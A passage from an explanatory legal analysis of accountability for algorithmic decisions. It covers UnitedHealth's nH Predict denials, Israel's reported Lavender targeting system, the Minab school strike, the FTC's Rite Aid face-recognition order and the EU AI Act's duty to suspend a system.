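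The auditors should not know what the software predicted or what the insurer decided, because either could influence them. Two auditors should review each case, using only the information available when coverage ended, since clinicians often disagree about when someone is ready to go home. This would give an error rate for the denials but would not measure how much the software contributed to them. To measure that, the insurer could hide the predictions from randomly chosen coordinators and compare denials among their patients with denials among other coordinators' patients.

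If each case takes two hours of physicians' time at $200 an hour, the audit costs $40,000, about what Lokken's family says it paid for three months of care.

### The duty to investigate

An insurer that loses 18 of 20 appeals has notice that something may be wrong, although the reversal rate is a poor measure of how many of its denials are wrong. Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent, then favours an audit by a wide margin. Suppose that only 5% of 10,000 denials are wrong and each wrong denial does $10,000 of harm. The total harm is $5 million, so a $40,000 audit is worth its cost if it helps the insurer prevent just 1% of that harm, or $50,000.

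Constructive knowledge supports the same conclusion, because the easier it is for an insurer to check its error rate, the less it can rely on not knowing it. The insurer also saves money on every wrong denial that nobody appeals, so it has a financial reason not to check. That makes good faith a weak defense, even if the insurer's managers sincerely believe that their physicians decide well.

UnitedHealth may have done such an audit of its nursing-stay denials, and the documents it must give the plaintiffs might show whether it did. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that those documents will not be publicly available, so the public may not find out soon. The company must also identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members. If the plaintiffs could choose those members at random and have clinicians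 review their records, they could estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points.

Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that a review UnitedHealth completed in November 2026 found minor problems with how the insurer develops its medical policies but did not evaluate how staff apply them. Staff can still wrongly deny care under a sound policy if they misread a patient's records.

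The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, is also investigating UnitedHealth for possible breaches of the state's consumer law (Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). Federal law may block any part of the investigation that concerns Medicare Advantage, as it blocked most of the claims in Minnesota.

An appeals reviewer can restore one patient's benefits but cannot change how the insurer uses its software, so an insurer could repeatedly lose appeals and keep using the same system.

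### A target of 1%

The plaintiffs' strongest allegation that software replaced human judgment is that UnitedHealth told employees to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected. They cite the news site STAT for this claim, which UnitedHealth denies.

The effect of such a target depends on whether managers apply it to each patient, each employee or the whole company, which the complaint does not specify. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Medicare covers at most 100 days in a nursing facility for each period of illness, so a 1% margin would almost never allow an extra day. Staff who met the target for every patient would simply be carrying out the prediction.

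If the target applied to each employee's average, it would leave only a little room for patients to differ from their predictions. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days, and the predictions are right on average, but patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of about eight days. If every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, her average would fall within 1% of the prediction only about 14% of the time. To meet the target reliably, she would have to shorten some patients' stays to offset others' longer ones. Across 10,000 patients, individual differences would nearly cancel out, and the company would meet the target about 99% of the time without pressuring anyone.

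A company-wide figure could therefore be a harmless check on the software, but using the same figure in a nurse's performance review could lead nurses to treat predictions as rules. It would also make the evidence about accuracy unreliable, because the predictions will look very accurate if staff shorten stays to fit them. If the company later adds those stays to its database, the software will underestimate how much care patients need.

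Software assists a decision if the person making it would decide differently for patients with the same prediction but different conditions. If the outcome follows the prediction whatever the patient's records contain, the software has replaced that person's judgment. An insurer could test this by counting how often staff extend care past the predicted date and checking what happens to employees who do so often. The dates on which coverage ends would be weaker evidence, since they may cluster around the predicted dates only because staff schedule their reviews then.

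### Federal rules on algorithms in Medicare Advantage

Federal regulations similarly distinguish assistance from substitution. Under 42 CFR 422.101, the provision Tunheim cited, an insurer must use the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under 42 CFR 422.566, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

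The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said in a February 2024 memo that insurers can use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but cannot end post-acute care based on the prediction alone. They must reassess the patient before sending the notice, and coverage can end only if the patient no longer needs that level of care. Insurers break the rules if they use an algorithm that bases coverage decisions on a large dataset instead of the individual patient's circumstances.

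The current wording of the medical-necessity rule has applied to coverage only since January 2024, after most of the denials in the Lokken case. In November 2024 CMS proposed a further rule against discrimination by insurers' AI tools, but left it out of its April 2025 final rule.

The rules do not require an insurer to measure how often its denials are wrong. They also specify little about how much attention a physician must give each case, so an insurer could technically comply even if its physician approved every recommendation in seconds. *Automation bias* makes this a real risk if the physician sees the prediction. UnitedHealth claims that its medical directors decide without relying on the prediction, which would be an important safeguard if true.

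### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, although a light on their control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

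UnitedHealth's defence makes its physicians responsible for every denial. That is fair if they have the records, enough time and real freedom to approve more care. If the alleged targets and punishments exist, the company would be limiting the authority its defence relies on. The defendants in Lokken are companies, so the plaintiffs are not asking the nurses and doctors to pay, but the staff could still face discipline, complaints to licensing boards or the anger of a patient's family.

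The idea can also excuse people too easily. A medical director who signed a denial without opening the file still had control over the decision if they could have approved a longer stay.

### What an employee who doubts the tool can do

A coordinator can notice that a patient cannot climb the stairs to his front door even if she does not understand nH Predict, so Selbst's worry about undetectable errors matters less here. It is reasonable to expect her to read the therapist's notes, speak to the nursing facility and record why she disagrees with a predicted date. UnitedHealth says she can also approve further care herself and use her clinical judgment to set the next review.

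Like the nurse on the hypothetical ward, she cannot work out the error rate herself. But if she keeps seeing predictions that are too short for, say, stroke patients, she should report the pattern, and the company should check its records for it.

Her obligations are harder to judge if she could lose her job for speaking up. She can't reasonably be expected to risk dismissal over every prediction that looks a day or two short. But she should not write that a patient is ready to go home when she believes he is not, since the physician who decides may rely on her notes. The physician has less excuse, because federal rules make him responsible for checking the denial. Pressure from managers may make him less blameworthy for approving a denial he doubts, but it does not make the denial reasonable, and it adds to the insurer's fault.

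## Military commanders and AI-recommended targets

Armies now use decision-support systems to propose people and buildings to strike. Unlike an insurer's denial, an air strike can't be appealed, so most of the checking has to come before the attack. Much of the legal debate concerns two cases. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved targets from a system they knew was wrong about one time in ten. In Iran, a missile hit a girls' school that an American database reportedly still listed as a military site.

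### The rules for choosing a target

Under the rule of *distinction*, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighters and arms depots. The rule of *proportionality* forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Under the treaty, if there is doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house has no military use.

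Israel, the United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but they are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) concludes that the duty to verify is probably customary, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross also lists distinction, proportionality and the duty to cancel as custom. Not everything in the protocol has that status. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that Israel has no duty under custom to carry out the legal review of new weapons and methods that Article 36 requires.

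### The reasonable commander

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came in force. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of criminal responsibility for the destruction, though it convicted him of other crimes. The judges suspected the destruction had been unnecessary, but they assessed his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time.

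Later courts have kept the ban on hindsight but require a commander's judgment to be reasonable as well as honest. In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers call this the "reasonable commander" test. It closely resembles the standard of reasonable reliance for nurses and police officers, except that a commander may have less time to decide and may face an enemy who is trying to deceive him.

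"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if the civilian lives it would save outweigh the military burden, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. This test is close to Learned Hand's formula, and the benefit of a precaution likewise depends on how high the risk already is. Halving an error rate of 20% spares 100 people in every 1,000 from a wrong listing, while halving a rate of 1% spares five. However, the commander bears the military burden while civilians on the other side bear the risk, so he has a motive to overestimate the burden.

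### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. They said it gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and searched for similar features in everyone else, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target reached his home, where the military would attack.

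Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after officers checked a sample of its results by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. According to Scharf and Bazzy, analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups had no known female operatives, so a woman on the list was evidence of a mistake.

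The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. The military's and the officers' accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war, when commanders were pressing them for more targets. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of individual approvals, so the legal analysis below assumes that the officers' disputed account is right.

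### What a 10% error rate says about one person

If 10% of the 37,000 entries were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The number of people killed by mistake can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the military attacked.

The 10% error rate is an average, so the chance of being a civilian could vary from person to person on the list. Suppose that 20,000 of them had very high scores and that Lavender was wrong about 3% of these, or 600 people. The other 3,100 errors would then fall among the 17,000 people with lower scores, an error rate of about 18%. A man just above the threshold would have at least that chance of being a civilian, so an officer who quoted the average for him would understate the risk.

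The 10% figure also depends on what counted as an error. One officer said the numbers changed constantly because they depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. The sample was reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and employed clerks and teachers as well as fighters. A clerk could therefore count as a correct identification even if he was legally a civilian.

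Other intelligence can greatly change the chance that a marked man is a militant. At 90%, the odds that he is one are 9 to 1. If an officer finds an intercepted call of a kind ten times as common among militants as among people wrongly marked, the odds rise to 90 to 1, and the chance of a mistake falls to about 1%. If the officer instead learns that the man's phone used to belong to somebody else, and this is ten times as common among people wrongly marked, the chance of a mistake rises to about 53%. Such evidence helps only if Lavender has not already used it in scoring the man.

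The check that officers described could correct few of these errors. If a tenth of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, a perfect check would remove those 370 and leave 3,330 men, lowering the error rate from 10% to 9.1%.

Locating the target adds another chance of error. If the tracking software was also wrong one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, the chance that a militant was inside a targeted house drops to 81%.

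### Whether a known error rate makes the attacks unlawful

The law sets no maximum error rate. *Galić* forbids an attack when it is not reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant, and what is reasonable depends on the alternatives. A soldier who sees a man raise what looks like a rifle may have to act on less than 90% certainty. When the target is asleep at home, the army usually has time to have someone read his file, although it may lose him if he moves.

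The law of war scholar Michael Schmitt takes a relatively permissive view of such systems in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Schmitt, as quoted by Wolf, says an analyst "could perform the same task manually", though usually less quickly and comprehensively. On this reading, Lavender is one more source of intelligence, and the legal question is whether the commander acted reasonably on all the information he had. Human analysts also make mistakes, and if they would have been wrong 15% of the time, switching to the software would have protected civilians, at least if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

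Wolf accepts that software need not be less accurate than people, but he says the duty to verify covers decisions made long before an analyst sees a name, including whether to use Lavender, which features it looks for and where to set the threshold. Each decision affects how many civilians end up on the list, so each requires all feasible precautions, the most basic of which is measuring the error rate. If the error rate is extremely high and the human reviewers do not correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. At lower rates, the army has to ask whether it could feasibly do better.

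One way to reduce false identifications is to raise the threshold, but as in a police face search, this also misses more of the people being sought. In Wolf's invented example, 99% of people who show every suspicious feature are militants, but half of all militants lack at least one feature and are left off the list. An army may find that unacceptable. However, it cannot claim to have weighed the tradeoff unless it has estimated, at several thresholds, how many militants it would miss and how many other people it would wrongly list.

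Schmitt's comparison with manual work also has a limit. An analyst who builds a target file by hand has to read the evidence about the target, which provides some verification. An officer who receives a name from the system and checks only the target's sex skips the work that made the manual method acceptable.

An attack can be unlawful even if the target was correctly identified. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 that killed Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and more than 125 civilians. Israeli forces had located him with an experimental AI tool that analysed his phone calls. Because the tool had found the right man, the legal argument is about proportionality, and a low error rate in identifying targets does not show that an attack was proportionate. Lavender did not estimate civilian harm, so someone had to do that separately for each attack.

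### When approving a list stops being verification

Sampling a list does not verify each target on it. If officers check 400 names and find 40 mistakes, they can estimate that a tenth of the list is wrong, but removing those 40 still leaves about 3,660 wrong names that they have not identified. The sample also gives the army notice that thousands of the people its commanders may attack are probably listed by mistake, so a commander can no longer say he did not know how often Lavender was wrong.

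A reviewer verifies a target only if he looks at information that could lead him to reject a man wrongly on the list. By that standard, the 20-second check verified nothing about the men. A longer check can also fail if the reviewer sees only the score. Experiments on face matching suggest that hurried reviewers rely more on a system's advice.

Whether a better check was feasible depends partly on how long it would have taken. At 20 seconds per name, 100 analysts could review 37,000 names in about two hours. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 62 hours, or eight working days. If the longer review caught half of the mistakes, it would take 1,850 people off the list. Analysts would also wrongly reject a few militants.

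Eight days is a significant delay in the first weeks of a war, but not every attack would have to wait that long. The army could review the highest-ranking targets first and attack them as it went. It could leave the junior members, whose deaths would bring the least advantage, until last. With 1,850 people at stake, it is hard to see how ten minutes per name could have been infeasible. This conclusion would change if the longer check caught hardly anyone, which an army could test on a few hundred names.

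### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials say that more than 175 children and teachers died, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Other counts are somewhat lower. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren.

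The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, a wall separated it from the compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by the Air Force Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show new entrances from about the same time and a play area by 2017. The school also had its own website.

People briefed on a preliminary American inquiry said that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and had written a note about it, but that the note never reached the strike's planners because the relevant systems were not connected, according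 to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*.

The military used AI in the wider campaign. Senior officials said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake at Minab, which they attributed to human error.

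| Claim about Minab | Basis | Standing in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American forces probably hit the school | Preliminary military inquiry, as described to reporters | Pentagon had published no findings; President Trump doubted it |
| The coordinates came from outdated data | People briefed on the inquiry | Reported by several outlets, not officially confirmed |
| Maven helped select targets in the campaign | Senior officials | Acknowledged |
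| Maven or Claude processed the school's record | Inference from how widely the military used them | Not established |
| AI made officers less likely to check the record | Inference from research on automation and speed | Not established |

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In July a Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was still under way.

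Officials who blame human error may be leaving out the role of software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that software can shape the earlier stages of a decision that a person makes at the end. This is true in general, but the article makes its account of Maven conditional on the military having used it for this strike. A person could have copied the old coordinates into a plan without any AI, and the mistake would look the same from outside.

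The duty to verify does not depend on the answer. The school was a fixed building and the attackers chose the day the war began, so they had more time to verify the target than a pilot who spots a moving vehicle. Intelligence officers were supposed to check old data against newer satellite imagery, and journalists identified the school from public sources.

That last comparison relies partly on hindsight, because the journalists knew which building to examine and the planners had a very long list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the related point that reviewers who had the old information and did not compare new images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But the age of the record was a reason to compare the images. If that takes 15 minutes per site, 50 analysts could check 2,000 sites in ten hours, which looks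 feasible given the risk of striking a school full of children.

### How software can spread an error it did not create

Suppose a database still lists a building as a naval barracks, which it was ten years ago. Targeting software reads the entry, ranks the building by its apparent importance, matches it with a weapon and adds it to a list. Every step works as designed. A planner now sees the barracks on a map, in a ranking and in a strike plan. These can look like three pieces of evidence, but all three come from one old entry.

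The bigger problem is volume. In this invented comparison, 2% of entries are out of date, and a check against new imagery catches 80% of those.

| | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share checked against new imagery | All | One in ten |
| Outdated entries among the targets | 1 | 20 |
| Outdated entries that pass | 0.2 | 18.4 |

The software has added no errors of its own, but it produces 20 times as many targets and lets through 92 times as many outdated entries. The number of targets grew faster than the number of people who could check them.

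Woodcock and Dorsey believe that something like this happened at Minab. They cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, nearly one a minute, although Völkerrechtsblog puts the figure for four days at almost 2,000. They think the delays that software removes are useful because that is when people notice that something is wrong. They also fear that if every army works at this speed, courts will come to treat hurried checks as what a reasonable commander does.

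Courts need not treat common practice as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other owners had supplied them, because a whole trade can lag behind reasonable care. By the same reasoning, hasty review of AI-recommended targets would not become reasonable just because armies commonly did it.

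Software could also have prevented the error. A program can exclude any target whose record is more than, say, three years old, or compare new images with old ones and flag a new wall. An army that uses software to find targets faster, but not to find outdated records, would have to explain that choice under Wolf's reading of Article 57.

### Who knew that the database was out of date

Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst says his colleagues routinely warned their superiors about old records. Internal rules required a review of each developed target every three to five years, but many facilities went far longer without one, and the agency's leaders allegedly considered this acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should therefore have known of the risk, and that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably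 reckless.

The allegation comes from one former employee and concerns the agency more than the commander who ordered the strike. A commander could also know that a database contains old records without knowing that a particular barracks is now a school. Still, he can use a warning about old records to decide which targets to check again, just as a nurse can use the study to decide which patients to examine. If he received the warning, he had reason to check every old entry on his list, but if others kept it from him, more of the fault lies with them.

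An earlier case shows how hard it can be to assign blame when one agency relies on another's information. In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because American planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office and their databases listed the embassy at an old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. But it recommended no charges over the embassy bombing, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency.

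### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an attack on people he knows to be civilians commits a war crime himself. *Command responsibility* covers crimes that his subordinates commit without such an order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable only if he had *effective control* over the forces, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. He must also have known, or in the circumstances "should have known", that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and he must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them for investigation.

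"Should have known" is a form of constructive knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a stricter test, which required that the commander already had information that put him on notice. The measures a commander must take are also limited. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial court had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

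Command responsibility is hard to apply to mistaken strikes because it makes a commander liable for his subordinates' crimes, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. An analyst who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack civilians, so he has probably committed no war crime, even if he was careless. In that case, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Honest belief did not help the farmer in *Vaughan v Menlove*, who was sued for negligence, but it can be a complete defence to a charge of attacking civilians. Some courts leave less room for this defence, and the tribunal in *Galić* accepted recklessness as enough.

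The state can still be responsible for failing to take precautions, and may owe compensation, but that puts nobody on trial.

### The proposal to treat AI systems as subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close this gap by treating targeting systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders must train their troops, intervene when they are about to break the law, and discipline those who do. Training would mean designing and testing the software to comply with distinction and proportionality, and correcting its errors. Intervening would mean monitoring its recommendations and being able to override or halt them. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system, since punishing software makes no sense.

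Scharf and Bazzy would count developers and procurement officials, as well as officers in the field, as commanders of a kind, because they also influence which targets appear on the screen. Courts could then convict them if they should have known what the system would do. People who build or buy such a system could no longer protect themselves by learning as little as possible about it.

The main objection is that command responsibility presupposes human subordinates who commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite Guido Acquaviva's *Crimes without Humanity?* (2023), which notes that the doctrine is human-centred and therefore hard to apply to the conduct of autonomous weapons. Software has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it cannot commit a crime that requires them, even if it is called a subordinate. The doctrine also requires effective control, and a developer who finished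 work two years before a war has no power to stop a strike.

They also suggest treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people around it as accessories, which raises a similar difficulty. This suggestion relies on the case of Germain Katanga, whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 for helping to arm the attackers of a Congolese village. Katanga contributed to a group of people who meant to commit crimes, but a targeting system has no such purpose, and the officers who use it may all believe they are attacking soldiers.

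Courts could deal with the worst cases without either idea. A commander who approves a method that he knows will hit large numbers of civilians has made that decision himself, and prosecutors could charge him with launching indiscriminate attacks. To punish ordinary carelessness, legislators would have to create a new offence, or armies would have to use their own disciplinary codes. The duties that Scharf and Bazzy list still sensibly describe what a careful commander does with such a system, whether or not breaking them is a war crime.

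### What a commander must do before using the system again

After a mistaken strike, the commander has to find out what caused it. The record may have been old, the software may have misread a good record, the location may have been wrong, or a reviewer may have missed a clear warning. Each cause has a different remedy. Retraining reviewers, for example, will not correct errors in the database. The commander therefore needs to preserve the data, the recommendation and the record of who approved it before anyone updates the system.

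A commander cannot wait for the full inquiry before protecting other civilians. If early evidence points to old records, he should withdraw every remaining target whose record is equally old. Suppose 200 of 1,000 planned targets have not been reviewed for five years. Checking them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, so 20 analysts could finish in a day. Attacks on the other 800 can continue, provided nothing suggests the fault affects them too. If he does not yet know what went wrong, he cannot tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones and should go back to verifying each target without the system's help.

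He also has to tell the agency that keeps the database, which has to correct it, and commanders elsewhere, who may be planning attacks from the same entries. If he suspects that someone broke the law, he has to report it for investigation. Even if nobody did, the procedure may still need to change. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a Pentagon review found no violation of the law of war, but it blamed confirmation bias and poor communication and recommended changes to how strike teams work.

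The public cannot tell how much of this happened after Minab. The Pentagon delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, more than two dozen senators were still asking for a list of corrective actions. The military may have corrected its database privately. If it did not, and another outdated entry leads to a strike on another school, the officers responsible will find it much harder to argue that they had no reason to doubt the record.

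## Laws and orders that require an organisation to stop

No court or regulator in the earlier cases ordered a deployer to switch its system off. Detroit's police accepted limits on face recognition but kept it, and hospitals decided for themselves whether to keep using the sepsis alert. In December 2023 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted much stricter terms with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, agreeing not to use face recognition for five years and to shut down any similar system whose risks it could not control. The European Union's AI Act contains a general shutdown duty of this kind, but the duty will not apply to anyone until December 2027.

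### Face-match alerts in Rite Aid's stores

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC, employees built a watchlist by uploading pictures of people the company suspected of crimes in its stores. Managers told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were of poor quality, such as stills from security cameras or photos taken on employees' phones.

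When the software matched a customer to the list, employees received an alert on a company phone. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false positives, some of which were obvious from the location alone. In one five-day period, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a picture that produced over 1,000 alerts, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Those alerts made up nearly 5% of all alerts in that period.

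These mistakes harmed customers. CBS News, citing the complaint, reported that an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, describes an alert that matched a Black woman to a picture of someone employees had described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the error.

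The complaint also alleges that Rite Aid never asked either of its vendors for test results, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. A later version of the software let employees report a "bad match". Rite Aid required them to do so but, according to the FTC, did nothing to make sure they did. Employees still recorded thousands of false alerts, according to the FTC, which the privacy group EPIC quotes in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. Rite Aid therefore had notice of the problem, although it never worked out an error rate. It could have found the worst entries without a study by searching its alerts for people who had apparently visited New York and California on the same day.

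Rite Aid replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. According to Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal, the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. Hundreds of stores could still be a minority of the chain's more than 2,000. Stopping in 2020 made further harm less likely, but it does not refute allegations about the previous eight years.

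### The three-part test for an unfair practice

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended or knew of the harm, so good faith is not a defence.

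The injury was substantial if, as alleged, employees followed and searched customers, accused them in front of their families, and turned some away without their medicines. Humiliation alone might not have been enough, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Losing access to a prescription, or facing the police over somebody else's theft, is a more concrete harm.

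Customers also had little chance of avoiding the injury, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. A sign at the door would have helped some of them avoid it, but not a patient who had to pick up a prescription at the only pharmacy nearby.

Rite Aid's best argument was about benefits. Less theft can mean lower prices and safer staff, and the software presumably caught some real shoplifters. But the FTC alleged that Rite Aid used face recognition "without taking reasonable steps" to prevent harm from false matches, not that using it is unfair in itself. The benefit to weigh against the injuries is therefore what the company saved by failing to test the software, reject blurred pictures or train its staff, which was probably modest. This comparison is close to Learned Hand's formula. Rite Aid would also have struggled to prove a larger benefit,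 because it allegedly kept no accurate records of what happened after each alert.

Rite Aid settled without a court deciding the allegations, which it neither admitted nor denied under the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The settlement binds only Rite Aid and sets no precedent, although other retailers can read it as a guide to what the FTC then considered reasonable. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the FTC called the case its first enforcement action over alleged discrimination through automated decision-making.

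### The five-year ban and the duty to discontinue

The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. It also requires the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

Rite Aid would have other duties for any later security system that uses customers' faces, voices, gait or other physical traits. It would have to test the system under conditions like those in its stores before switching it on and at least once a year afterwards. It would have to measure how often the system is wrong and whether the error rate differs by race, sex, age or disability, and check the system's answers against other evidence, such as identity documents. Police reviews that only compare the same two faces again lack this check against other evidence. Rite Aid would also have to train staff about automation bias and record whether each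 alert was right and what employees did about it.

One of the smaller rules would require Rite Aid to remove, at least once a month, any picture linked to two or more false alerts. This rule would have prevented much of the alleged harm. If Rite Aid had done so in 2020, the picture from the Bronx could not have gone on producing false alerts for months.

Rite Aid must discontinue a system if the company lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate. It must also do so if it has reason to believe that wrong results risk causing substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress, and changes to its safeguards do not substantially remove that risk in good time.

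Under this order's rule about evidence, the company bears the burden of proof, and not having measured its errors is enough to require it to stop. In the American cases on police databases, the defendant had to show that errors were routine.

The rule about injury gives the company a chance to correct the problem first, but it is strict in that it does not consider the system's benefits. Rite Aid would have to stop using even a system that prevented many robberies if it posed a substantial risk to innocent customers that the company could not remove. That may be sensible for shop security, where a guard can watch the door instead, but it would be a poor rule for hospitals.

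Nobody is likely to find out how these duties would work in Rite Aid's stores, because the company went bankrupt a second time and closed its last stores in October 2025.

### Article 26(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include police face searches and many medical devices. Most of these duties apply to providers, but Article 26 applies to deployers. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets out their duty to stop.

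A deployer must first monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. The duty is much heavier if the provider tells hospitals to compare missed cases between groups every month than if it only tells them to watch for error messages. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following their industry's governance rules.

A deployer must suspend use of a system when it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to the instructions may result in the system presenting a risk. As with notice, the deployer does not need to have drawn that conclusion itself if the facts gave it reason to. It does not need proof either, since the harm only has to be possible. But the risk has to come from using the system as instructed. If a hospital has set the alert threshold outside the recommended range, its first duty is to follow the instructions,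 as Article 26(1) requires.

Under Article 24, a distributor must act only if information it already holds gives it reason to think that a system breaks the rules (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 26(5), which covers deployers, contains no such limit. A court could conclude that deployers must also act on what proper monitoring would have revealed, which would amount to constructive knowledge. It could equally treat the difference as loose drafting.

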